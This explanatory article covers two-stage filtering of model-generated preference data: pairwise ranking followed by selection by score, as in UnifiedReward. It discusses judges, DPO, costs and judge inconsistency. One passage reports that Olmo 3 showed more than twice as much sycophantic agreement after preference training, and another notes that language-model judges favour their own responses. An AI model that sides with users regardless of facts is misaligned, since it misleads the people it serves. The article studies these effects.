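# Filtering model-generated preference data in two stages: pairwise ranking, then selection by score

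## What is model-generated preference data, and how does a judge compare or score outputs?

Preference data is used to train generative models. Each item, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two outputs for it, the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training on many pairs makes a model more likely to produce outputs like the chosen ones and less likely to produce outputs like the rejected ones. Developers of chatbots and image generators use this data late in training, once the model can write fluent text or draw a plausible picture. At first people decided which output was better, but now models often produce both outputs and a model chooses between them. Its decisions can be wrong, and few developers can check hundreds of thousands of them by hand. Two-stage filtering is one response to that problem. A model first compares outputs in pairs, then scores them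 one by one, and both sets of results determine which pair enters the dataset.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a software library for training models, gives a minimal example of a preference pair. The prompt is "The sky is", the chosen output is "blue.", and the rejected output is "green." The pair does not record how much better the chosen output is, or why. Real pairs have the same form, but with page-long answers or images instead of single words.

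### Why developers let models produce and label the pairs

The most obvious reason to use a model to label preferences is that it costs less. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he still updates, puts the cost of one preference label at roughly $1 to more than $10 from a human and under a cent from a model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for a model's. The 2023 estimate priced human work by the word and left out the cost of training annotators and setting up the labelling model, so the two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, but in both, a model's label is at least ten times cheaper.

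The saving matters because the datasets are large. The research institute Ai2 trained its open language model Olmo 3 on 260,000 preference pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). At Lambert's prices, human labels for all of them would cost between $260,000 and $2.6 million, and labels from a model less than $2,600. Ai2 used no judge for 125,000 of the pairs. It took the chosen output from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected output from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, assuming that the large model writes better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations.

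Developers also want data that fits the model they are training. A pair made from another model's outputs may correct mistakes that this model never makes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the mismatch grows during training, as the model's own text drifts away from a fixed dataset. In *CroCo* (2026), the language model EuroLLM-9B learned from pairs generated by a different model, aya-3B, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. Its scores rose by at most 1.7 points over the starting model, and often stayed flat or fell slightly. With pairs from its own outputs, EuroLLM-9B had improved in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the data's origin rather than its quality, since the effect appeared whichever model supplied the outside data.

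Still, matching data isn't required. The Olmo 3 model learned from the outputs of two Qwen models, yet *Olmo 3* (2025) reports consistent gains from every training stage after the first, including the preference stage.

Model labels are cheap, but collecting more of them does not correct their bias. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the switch to model labels as replacing the probability that a person would favour one output with the probability that a model would. Where the two differ systematically, a larger dataset only reproduces the difference more faithfully. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has little noise but a lot of bias, with side effects that can be hard to foresee. Olmo 3 may be an example. *Sycophantic Agreement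 Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version showed sycophantic agreement (siding with the user whatever the facts) more than twice as often after the preference stage as before. Training on the large-model-against-small-model pairs alone led to a higher rate than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone, so the labelling method seems to have mattered.

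### The generator, its candidates and the judge

The generator is the model that produces the outputs in the dataset, and it is usually also the model that developers then train on that dataset. For each prompt, developers sample N outputs, called candidates, from the generator. The candidates differ because sampling is random. The judge is whatever model labels the candidates.

Some judges are reward models, which developers train to predict which outputs people prefer, or how good an output is. The standard design adds a small linear layer to a language model. That layer computes a single number, rather than the next word, from the model's internal state at the end of the text. The training data is itself a set of preference pairs, so human judgement often influences the scores even when no person looks at the new dataset. Other judges are general models, such as GPT-4o, with no special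 training for the task. A developer writes a prompt with the question, the output and some criteria, then extracts a score or a choice from the reply.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a slightly different distinction, between discriminative reward models, which return only a number, and generative ones, which write out a judgement in text. Generative judges include prompted general models and models with extra training in judging, such as UnifiedReward, which is used in the clearest published version of two-stage filtering. In the direct comparisons the paper reviews, generative judges typically beat discriminative ones built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, but they usually took longer to run. Many discriminative models also lose accuracy on questions unlike those in their training data.

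Neither sort of judge is neutral. Lambert cites work showing that language models are inconsistent evaluators and rate their own responses above those of other models. He still thinks most developers do not need to train their own judge, because the leading general models have already been trained extensively in judging.

### Comparing two outputs, or scoring one

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the prompt and two outputs and picks the better one, such as "blue" over "green". In pointwise scoring, it receives the prompt and only one output and returns a number, such as 9 out of 10 for "blue".

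Comparing every pair of N candidates takes N(N−1)/2 verdicts, which is 10 for five candidates and 120 for sixteen. A verdict alone also doesn't show how far apart the two outputs are. Scoring each candidate separately takes only N judgments and gives a margin, the difference in score between the chosen and rejected outputs. But a judge that scores in whole numbers from 1 to 10 will often give two candidates the same score, even when a side-by-side comparison would rank one above the other.

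The usual bridge between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the quality scores of the two outputs, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any difference z between them into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. If the scores are equal, each output should win half the time.

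Developers train a reward model by fitting this formula to the outcomes of many comparisons, adjusting the model's scores to make those outcomes as probable as possible. For each pair, training minimizes the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if A is the chosen output and 1.31 if B is. Although the model learns from pairwise comparisons, it gives each output a pointwise score.

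The formula makes a strong assumption that each output to a given prompt has one hidden quality number and that nothing else affects the odds. Under this assumption, the odds cannot form a cycle. If A is more likely than not to beat B, and B to beat C, then r(A) > r(B) > r(C), so C cannot be the favourite against A. Single verdicts can still form a cycle by chance. If C has a quality of 0 in the example and the judge gives one independent verdict on each of the three pairs, this happens about 13 per cent of the time. The model excludes only cycles that persist when the judge repeats the comparisons many times.

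People and models can both violate the assumption. They may prefer answer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity. A reward model that only returns scores can't express this cycle, because its comparisons follow the order of the scores. A generative judge compares and scores answers in separate requests. Its design doesn't force the results to agree, and in practice they sometimes don't.

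### What training does with a pair

Once the pairs exist, the commonest simple way to train on them is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for language models. The older procedure fits a reward model to the pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the generator's reward, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to that problem. The best model under the penalty is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r expresses the reward through the probabilities of the two models, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula that term cancels, because both outputs answer the same prompt. What remains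 is a loss with no separate reward model in it:

loss = −log sigmoid( β · log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β · log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] )

Here x is the prompt, π is the model in training, and π(chosen | x) is the probability that π gives to the chosen output. The reference model π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the generator from before this stage. Each fraction therefore measures how much more probable the output has become since training began. The developer sets the constant β, which controls how close the model stays to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues call β times the logarithm of the fraction an implicit reward. The loss falls as the implicit reward of the chosen output rises above that of the rejected one.

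In this formula, DPO uses only the order of the two outputs, not the judge's scores. A pair with nearly equal scores therefore counts as much as one with a large gap, and DPO does not check whether the order is correct.

If a pair is in the wrong order, the gradient, which is the direction in which training moves the model, points toward the worse output. Each step raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, scaled by a weight of sigmoid(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) shows that this weight is one half when the two rewards are equal, close to 0 when the chosen output's reward is much higher, and close to 1 when the rejected output's reward is much higher.

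Swapping the labels on the sky pair makes "green" the chosen output. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the weight is one half with either labelling. The swapped pair then cancels one correctly labelled copy. If the model has meanwhile learned from other data to favour "blue" by an implicit reward of 2, the correct pair has a weight of only 0.12, since there is little left to learn from it. The swapped pair has a weight of 0.88 and pushes about seven times as hard, in the wrong direction. This happens because DPO gives more weight to pairs where the model disagrees with the label, and it can't tell whether the model or the label is wrong. Developers can't simply remove the weighting, because in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

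Such pairs may be common. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, it gave the chosen output the higher score in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. The remainder shows how often a second judge would have reversed the order, but it is not an error rate, because the reward model also makes mistakes and some of the paired outputs are nearly identical.

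Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, which makes the probability of a finished image intractable to compute. Diffusion-DPO therefore uses an adapted loss that compares how well the trained model and the reference model predict the noise added to each image (*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025). Computing the exact loss over all the steps is also impractical, so Diffusion-DPO minimises an upper bound on it (*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, 2026).

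### From N scores to one pair

The simplest way to build a pair from scores is to have the judge score all N candidates, then take the highest-scoring one (best-of-N) as the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one (worst-of-N) as the rejected output. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with five candidates per prompt, a number chosen to balance variety against the compute needed for sampling. The online form of DPO described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* repeats this selection at every training step, on fresh candidates from the current model.

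Suppose the five scores are 9, 9, 6, 5 and 2. The rule pairs a 9 with the 2, for a margin of 7, and discards the other three candidates. *OffSeeker* (2026), which concerns agents that carry out long research tasks, instead pairs each of the top two candidates with each of the bottom two. These scores would give four pairs, two with a margin of 7 and two with a margin of 4. *OffSeeker* then drops any pair in which the chosen output did not score strictly higher, which happens when the judge gives most candidates the same score. This leaves about 21,000 pairs.

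Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs makes their order fairly reliable if the judge's errors are small relative to the gap between the scores. It also favours outputs that the judge has overrated, since an error in an output's favour can put it at the top. The two outputs that scored 9 can only be separated by chance or by their place in the list. Comparing them directly would break the tie but require one more call to the judge.

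## How does ranking in pairs followed by selection by score work?

A comparison between the two 9s in that example would only break a tie. The developers of UnifiedReward compare candidates for every prompt, whether or not any scores tie. Wang, Zang and colleagues, in the model card *Unified-Reward-7B* (2025), present UnifiedReward as the first reward model to judge both generated images and videos and written answers about them. It can compare two outputs or score one, so a single model supplies both kinds of verdict in the procedure:

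1. Sample N candidates from the generator for one prompt. The developers set N to 10.
2. Group the candidates into N/2 pairs, so that each candidate belongs to exactly one pair.
3. Show the judge each pair and ask which output is better. Put the winner on a chosen list and the loser on a rejected list.
4. Have the judge score all N candidates, one at a time.
5. Take the highest-scoring candidate on the chosen list as the chosen output, and the lowest-scoring candidate on the rejected list as the rejected output.

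The developers call steps 2 and 3 "pair ranking" and steps 4 and 5 "point sifting". The five comparisons in pair ranking divide the ten candidates into winners and losers but don't put them in order, which would take at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. Each candidate's place depends on a single opponent, so even if the judge never makes a mistake, the second-best candidate lands on the rejected list one time in nine, when it is paired with the best. The fourth-best lands there one time in three, and the seventh-best reaches the chosen list just as often.

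Selecting by score alone skips the lists and takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of all N candidates. *Anyprefer* works this way, and so does *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains language models to reframe the explanations people give for events.

The UnifiedReward paper applies the two-stage rule to four generators: SDXL-Turbo for images, T2V-Turbo for videos, LLaVA-OneVision 7B for questions about images and LLaVA-Video 7B for questions about videos. It uses 10,000 preference pairs for video generation and 14,000 for each of the other tasks. Each generator was then trained with DPO for three epochs, or passes through the data, and scores rose on most of the paper's benchmarks. The DPO constant β was 0.1 for the two generators that write text and 5,000 for the two that make images or videos. Those values aren't comparable, because β multiplies log-probabilities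 in ordinary DPO and differences in noise-prediction error in the diffusion version.

### How one model learned to compare and to score

UnifiedReward started as LLaVA-OneVision 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that takes in images, video and text and writes text. VLRewardBench is a test of 1,250 examples in which a judge must pick the better of two answers about an image. An earlier version of *Unified-Reward-7B* reports that LLaVA-OneVision 7B had an accuracy of 29.6 per cent on this test, which is worse than guessing. After the training described below, accuracy was 66.1 per cent.

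For that training, the developers assembled about 236,000 samples from existing datasets, eight of which appear in *Unified-Reward-7B*, and collected no new labels. The largest, LLaVA-Critic-113k, makes up nearly half of the total and covers answers to questions about images. VideoFeedback contains people's scores for 37,600 videos from 11 generators. LiFT-HRA adds about 20,000 human annotations of videos, each with a score and a reason for it, and ShareGPTVideo-DPO adds 16,000 preference pairs of answers about videos. The other four are HPD, OIP, EvalMuse and VideoDPO. The VideoDPO preferences come from an automatic scoring system rather than from people.

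The developers wrote both comparisons and scores as text so that they could train one model on them. For a comparison, the prompt contains the caption, two images, two criteria (how well each image matches the caption, and its overall visual quality) and an instruction to give a conclusion such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2." For a score, the prompt contains the caption, one image, the same criteria and an instruction to give a number from 1 to 5 after the words "Final Score:". Because the model writes its scores as text, it doesn't need the linear layer that a standard reward model adds to produce them.

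The model card has an example in which the question is what an image presents, and the image is a drawing of a seven. One answer is a long description of a black and white sketch of a line in the shape of a cross. The other is "This is a handwritten number seven." The comparison prompt contains both answers and instructs the judge to pick the better one. The scoring prompt contains only the short answer and instructs the judge to score it out of 100. Both prompts also instruct the judge to explain its reasoning. The sample code sets the temperature to 0, which removes the randomness from the judge's sampling. Repeating a question therefore returns the same verdict, even if it is wrong, so averaging repeated verdicts doesn't help.

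The answers are text, so software has to extract the verdicts. verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.unified_reward* does this for a later version of the scoring prompt, in which the model rates coherence, style and alignment with the caption from 1 to 5. The code searches the reply for score lines and converts them to numbers. The three dimensions match UnifiedReward 2.0, which the developers released in September 2025. The selection rule needs a single score per candidate, so anyone using these ratings for two-stage filtering must first combine them.

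The scoring scales and the criteria in the prompts both affect the selection. The judge scores images and answers about videos from 1 to 5, but videos from 1 to 4. If it gives whole numbers, at least two of ten candidates must share a score on the five-point scale, and at least three on the four-point scale. For videos, the comparison prompt names caption alignment and overall quality, while the scoring prompt names five dimensions, including the amount of motion. A beautiful but almost motionless video could therefore win its comparison and still get a middling score, even if the judge made no mistake in either answer.

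For both images and videos, the comparison prompt also allows the judge to declare a tie. A tied pair has no winner for the chosen list or loser for the rejected list, so anyone implementing the procedure needs an extra rule, such as tossing a coin or dropping both candidates.

The training data doesn't cover the two kinds of judgment evenly either. The developers list as a limitation that the balance between comparisons and scores varies from task to task, and they expect a more even mix to make the model more stable and consistent. When UnifiedReward is used for both stages of filtering, it may therefore have had less training for one stage than for the other.

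### Six candidates, four sets of verdicts

Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door" and the generator produces six images, A to F. The pairs are A with B, C with D, and E with F. To avoid ties, assume the judge scores out of 100 and gives A 90, B 60, C 75, D 40, E 70 and F 30. Only the comparison verdicts change from row to row in this table.

| Verdicts | Chosen list | Rejected list | Final pair | Margin |
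|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B, C beats D, E beats F | A 90, C 75, E 70 | B 60, D 40, F 30 | A over F | 60 |
| B beats A, C beats D, E beats F | B 60, C 75, E 70 | A 90, D 40, F 30 | C over F | 45 |
| A beats B, D beats C, E beats F | A 90, D 40, E 70 | B 60, C 75, F 30 | A over F | 60 |
| B beats A, D beats C, F beats E | B 60, D 40, F 30 | A 90, C 75, E 70 | B over E | −10 |

When all three comparisons agree with the scores, the final pair is A over F, the same pair that selection by scores alone would give.

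When A loses to B, the final pair becomes C over F. Image A may be sharp and well lit but show a bicycle with three wheels. The judge could miss the extra wheel when scoring A alone, but detect it when comparing A with an image of a two-wheeled bicycle. The comparison would then have kept a bad example out of the chosen position. But the judge could equally have erred in the comparison, which would produce the same lists. The procedure would then have discarded the best image and reduced the margin from 60 to 45.

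B beat A but scored only 60, so C takes A's place as the chosen output, although the judge never compared C with A. F has a much lower score than A, so F becomes the rejected output and A is left out of the dataset.

If the only conflict is between C and D, C moves to the rejected list and D to the chosen list. The final pair stays the same because A still has the highest score in the chosen list and F the lowest in the rejected list.

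### When the comparisons change the result

The example follows a general rule. What comes next is a deduction from the selection procedure, not a published finding.

Assuming no ties, selecting by score alone would make the highest-scoring of all N candidates the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output. Comparing candidates in pairs first changes this result only if the highest-scoring candidate loses its comparison or the lowest-scoring one wins. If the highest-scoring candidate wins, it goes on the chosen list and becomes the chosen output, because no other candidate there has a higher score. Likewise, if the lowest-scoring candidate loses, it goes on the rejected list and becomes the rejected output.

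Either event is a score-comparison conflict, since the top candidate's partner always has a lower score and the bottom candidate's partner always has a higher one. If a judge's comparisons always followed its scores, the first stage would be redundant. At N = 10, only the pairs containing the top and bottom candidates, at most two of the five, decide whether the result differs from selection by scores alone. The other pairs matter only if the top candidate loses or the bottom one wins, because they then help decide which candidate replaces it. In the last row of the table, A has lost, and C would have become the chosen output if it had beaten D.

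As a rough illustration, suppose that one comparison in ten contradicts the scores, independently of the others. If the top and bottom candidates are in different pairs, the chance that at least one of their two comparisons contradicts the scores is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. If they are in the same pair, the chance is 10 per cent. Random pairing puts them together one time in nine, so the comparisons would change the final pair for 18 per cent of prompts, or about 2,500 of 14,000.

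The real share could be lower or higher even at the same overall conflict rate. When ten candidates are ranked by score, the top one is on average five places above a random partner, while two random candidates are 3.7 places apart. Judges should contradict themselves less often across a wider gap. But a candidate may have come first because the judge overrated it, and an overrated candidate is more likely than others to lose a comparison. Only data from a particular judge can show which effect is larger.

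When the comparisons do have an effect, they exclude a candidate. If the top-scoring candidate loses its comparison, it can't become the chosen output. If N is at least 4, it can't become the rejected output either, because the rejected list then contains a candidate with a lower score. Likewise, the lowest-scoring candidate is excluded if it wins. Two-stage filtering can therefore keep an overrated image out of the dataset, but it doesn't teach the generator to avoid such images.

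The pairing also affects whether an output is vetoed. In the second row of the table, A lost to B. If A had been paired with D instead, it might have won and remained the chosen output, even with the same scores and the same judge.

The scores have more influence when there are more candidates. At N = 2, each list contains one candidate, so the single comparison determines the result and the scores have no effect. At N = 10, the comparisons rule out half of the candidates for each position, and the scores determine which of the remaining five is selected.

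Comparisons can affect the selection more when scores tie. Suppose that three of ten images score 5 out of 5. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* would choose among the three at random, whereas the two-stage rule excludes any that lost its pair. If two of the three were paired with each other, the comparison separates images that the scores could not, without contradicting the scores. This could happen often with scores from 1 to 5. It is the same tie-breaking that the two 9s needed, but it works only if the tied candidates happen to be partners. If several of them win their separate pairs, the tie remains.

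### What the procedure doesn't check

The judge has usually not compared the two outputs in the final pair with each other. When ten candidates are paired at random, the top candidate is equally likely to be paired with any of the other nine. So if all the verdicts agree with the scores, the chance that the judge has compared the final two outputs is 1 in 9. With six candidates, it is 1 in 5. Pairing candidates in the order they were sampled gives the same odds, because the generator draws each one independently.

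The other comparisons don't show whether A is better than F. In the first row of the table, A beat B and E beat F, but both verdicts would also be correct if the order from best to worst were E, F, A, B. The evidence that A is better than F comes from their scores of 90 and 30, which the judge gave without seeing the two together. A developer could check their order directly with one more comparison.

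The procedure also produces a preference pair for every prompt, however small the difference in score. For image generation, the developers drew 14,000 captions from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of image prompts and users' preferences, and ended up with 14,000 pairs. If all ten images for a caption score 4, the rule still picks a winner and a loser arbitrarily, and DPO treats that pair like any other.

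Scores-only methods often include a safeguard here. *BEACON* (2025), which studies how many samples a language model should draw, scores 16 candidates in its standard best-of-N set-up and drops the prompt if all the scores are identical. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* requires a margin of at least 0.5 and also filters out near-duplicates by measuring how much their wording overlaps. A developer could add both safeguards to the two-stage rule, since neither depends on skipping the pairwise comparisons.

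*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested which pairs to keep when training image generators. Researchers scored four images per prompt with ImageReward, a reward model, then trained with DPO on all six possible pairs, only the pair with the largest score margin, or pairs with small margins. Training on the largest-margin pair worked best, followed by training on all six, while training on small-margin pairs made performance worse. The test covers only one reward model and one way of sampling, but it suggests that nearly tied pairs can do harm as well as waste compute.

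In the extreme case, the chosen output has a lower score than the rejected one, as in the last row of the table, where B with 60 points beats E with 70. This happens only if the best score on the chosen list is below the worst score on the rejected list. Every winner then has a lower score than its own partner, so all N/2 comparisons must contradict the scores. At N = 10, with independent conflicts in one comparison out of five, that would happen for at most 1 prompt in 3,125, or four or five prompts in 14,000. The true number could be higher because conflicts probably aren't independent, since a prompt that is hard to judge in one comparison may be hard to judge in all five. Requiring a positive margin would remove these pairs without extra computation.

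### What it costs

At N = 10, the judge makes 5 comparisons and gives 10 scores, for a total of 15 judgments per prompt. Scoring alone takes 10 judgments, and comparing all pairs takes 45. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes two common ways to build human preference datasets: label a single pair per prompt, or generate a small number of outputs and label every pair among them. UnifiedReward's five comparisons fall between one pair and all pairs. The gap between two-stage filtering and comparing all pairs widens as N grows, and at N = 16 they take 24 and 120 judgments respectively.

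If each judgment takes one second and the judge handles one at a time, the costs for 14,000 prompts are:

| Method at N = 10 | Judgments per prompt | Total judgments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 10 | 140,000 | 39 hours |
| Two-stage filtering | 15 | 210,000 | 58 hours |
| Comparisons of all pairs | 45 | 630,000 | 175 hours |

The comparisons add about 19 hours to the scoring, and running ten copies of the judge in parallel would cut the two-stage total to about 6 hours. One second is only a convenient figure. For a comparison, the judge must process two images or videos instead of one. In the model card's example, it is also told to give detailed reasoning and can write up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word), which takes far longer than writing a number. The table also leaves out the generator's work. For 14,000 prompts, the generator must produce 140,000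 outputs, and the final dataset keeps 28,000 of them. *BEACON* is meant to reduce this work. Its method starts with three samples per prompt and decides after each round whether more are worth drawing, up to 16.

Given the deduction about top and bottom candidates, a developer could also run the two-stage rule with fewer judgments. The developer would fix the pairs in advance, score all ten candidates, and then have the judge compare the top-scoring candidate with its partner. If the top candidate wins, it is the chosen output. If it loses, the developer moves down the scores until a candidate wins its pair. The developer finds the rejected output the same way, moving up from the lowest score until a candidate loses its pair. If there are no ties, the final pair is the same as with UnifiedReward's order of steps. When the top candidate wins its pair and the bottom candidate loses its pair,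 the judge makes at most 12 judgments instead of 15, which would save about 12 of the 58 hours.

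## How often do a judge's comparisons contradict its own scores, and why?

Comparisons change the outcome of two-stage filtering only when they contradict the judge's scores or break a tie. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often comparisons and scores conflict for several language models. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, they conflicted in 23.32 per cent of pairs.

Wang and colleagues took questions from two public chatbot tests, using 80 from MT-Bench, which covers everyday tasks such as writing and reasoning, and 500 from ArenaHard, which collects difficult requests from real users. Models ranging widely in ability, from Alpaca-13B to GPT-4o, supplied 10,800 pairs of answers, with each pair answering the same question. The judge scored answers from 1 to 5 and compared each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. If the two verdicts differed, they recorded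 a tie.

They count a pair as a conflict in any of three situations:

- The answer with the lower score wins the comparison.
- The scores differ, but the comparison ends in a tie.
- The scores are equal, but one answer wins the comparison.

Wang and colleagues report only the total conflict rate, which combines reversals, where the judge prefers the lower-scoring answer, with other kinds of conflict. In principle, a judge could have a conflict rate of 23 per cent without any reversals.

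### Ties and reversals

An older experiment does separate ties from reversals. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, sampled five answers per instruction from a single generator, Alpaca-7B. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored the answers from 1 to 7 and compared them in pairs, again in both orders. Human annotators judged a smaller sample. Adding up the matching cells of their results gives this breakdown:

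| Scores | Comparison | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) | People (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Tie | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Equal | One answer wins | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Different | Tie | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Different | Higher-scoring answer wins | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Different | Lower-scoring answer wins | 8.9% | 14.2% |

By the *TrustJudge* definition, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a conflict in 58 per cent of pairs, but fewer than a sixth of those conflicts were reversals. Among the pairs where both methods picked a winner, however, the rate of reversals was 38 per cent for the model and 34 per cent for people.

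Pairs with different scores matter most for two-stage filtering, because the comparison can reject a high-scoring candidate. In these pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the higher-scoring candidate about a third of the time and the lower-scoring one a fifth of the time, and declared a tie in the rest. When the scores were equal, it picked a winner slightly more than half the time. With this judge, the first stage would have broken many score ties as well as rejecting some candidates.

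GPT-3.5-Turbo is much weaker than current judges, so its contradiction rates probably don't apply to them. But the answers it judged all came from one generator, as they do in two-stage filtering. The answers in *TrustJudge* came from strong and weak models, which makes many pairs easier to judge. *TrustJudge*'s judges might contradict themselves more often on ten candidates from a single generator.

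### Comparisons that contradict each other

Wang and colleagues also checked whether a judge's comparisons were consistent with each other. They call three answers intransitive if A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C, or if A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie. A larger set of answers is intransitive if any three of its members are. For Llama-3.1-70B, 7.23 per cent of sets of four and 15.22 per cent of sets of five were intransitive. The second figure is higher partly because a set of five contains ten groups of three, while a set of four contains only four.

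The table gives the rates for four judges under ordinary judging and with two corrections that Wang and colleagues propose, one for scores and one for comparisons.

| Judge | Conflicts, ordinary | Conflicts, corrected | Intransitive sets of five, ordinary | Intransitive sets of five, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.15% | 54.69% | 17.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 23.75% | 37.03% | 8.46% |
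| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 14.89% | 15.22% | 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 22.60% | 24.33% | 6.01% |

Comparisons that all follow the scores can't be intransitive, so every intransitive group of three contains at least one comparison that conflicts with the scores. Intransitivity is a problem for methods that compare every pair, but it can't occur in UnifiedReward's procedure because each candidate appears in only one pair.

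Full cycles, with no ties, may be rare. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six judges on two collections of texts, and the share of full cycles rounded to 0.0 per cent in every test. Nearly all the intransitivity they found involved ties.

If a judge has compared every pair and given no ties, a developer can count the cycles from the number of wins alone. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend a formula from classical statistics for this. For n candidates, where candidate i has s_i wins:

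cycles = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i−1)/2

With five candidates, the first term is 10. If they have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, the sum is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, so there are no cycles. If they have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, the sum is 9 and there is one cycle, among the three candidates with two wins each. Five candidates can form at most five cycles, so the "coefficient of consistency" in the second case is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

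A judge's comparisons can be perfectly transitive and still be unreliable. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a method could generate a random order on each run, answer every comparison from it, and get a coefficient of 1. In their tests on ranking people for housing aid and emergency care, a Llama model's comparisons were the most transitive, but a Qwen model's rankings changed least from run to run.

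### Coarse scores

Comparisons and scores conflict partly because whole-number scores hide small differences. Judges make this worse by using only part of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that scores cluster near the top and often tie. It also found that two judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even rejected answers average scores between 7 and 8.

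Wang and colleagues recover some of the lost detail from the judge's probabilities. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each number it could write. In one of their examples, a judge assigns a probability of 0.62 to a score of 3 and 0.38 to a score of 4 for a travel blog post about Hawaii. At temperature 0, it writes 3. The expected value uses both numbers:

3 × 0.62 + 4 × 0.38 = 3.38

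Suppose a second post gets a probability of 0.90 for a 3 and 0.10 for a 4. The judge would again write 3, so the written scores tie, but the second post's expected value is 3.10, which puts the first post ahead by 0.28. If the judge also prefers the first post in a comparison, using the expected values removes the conflict.

The full method also has the judge score out of 100 before converting the result back to the five-point range. For Llama-3.1-70B, expected values on the five-point scale reduced conflicts from 23.32 to 17.08 per cent, the 100-point scale to 17.94 per cent, and the full method to 14.89 per cent. Finer scores removed about a third of this judge's conflicts, but only about a fifth of GPT-4o's. Some of the remaining conflicts involve tied comparisons or equal scores rather than reversals.

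Finer scores may also produce better training data. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on pairs selected with each kind of score, then compared its answers with reference answers to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2. The win rate was 20.93 per cent with five-point scores and 24.16 per cent with expected values on the 100-point scale. Correcting for answer length reduced the gain from 3.2 percentage points to 1.4, so longer answers explain part of it.

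### The order of the two outputs

Judges also have position bias, a tendency to favour an output because it comes first or second. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested this with pairs of passages that differed in relevance to a search query. Swapping their order changed the verdict in about 24 to over 45 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. Verdicts changed more often when the passages were close in relevance. The models seldom preferred the worse passage in both orders. Their confidence was almost the same for right and wrong verdicts, so a developer couldn't have used it to find the mistakes.

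The position a judge favours can change with the task. Brocai and Becker looked at pairs where swapping the texts changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict. The model had picked whichever text came first in 97 per cent of these pairs for school reading passages, but in only 3 per cent for student essays. A fixed correction for favouring the first position would improve the verdicts on the passages but worsen those on the essays.

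The usual solution is to compare each pair in both orders. At N = 10, this increases the number of judgments in two-stage filtering from 15 per prompt to 20. It also produces more ties, because a pair whose verdict changes with the order has no clear winner.

Wang and colleagues avoid many of those ties by adding up the probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.25 in the first order, then A 0.40 and B 0.50 after the swap, with the rest going to a tie. The written verdicts are A in the first order and B in the second, which would count as a tie. The probabilities add up to 1.10 for A and 0.75 for B, so A wins.

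This change produced the large fall in intransitivity shown in the table, but it improved accuracy much less. Llama-3.1-70B's comparisons matched the human-checked labels 80.42 per cent of the time before the change and 81.61 per cent after it. The gain was larger for Llama-3.2-3B, from 72.06 to 78.91 per cent.

### Seeing two outputs together

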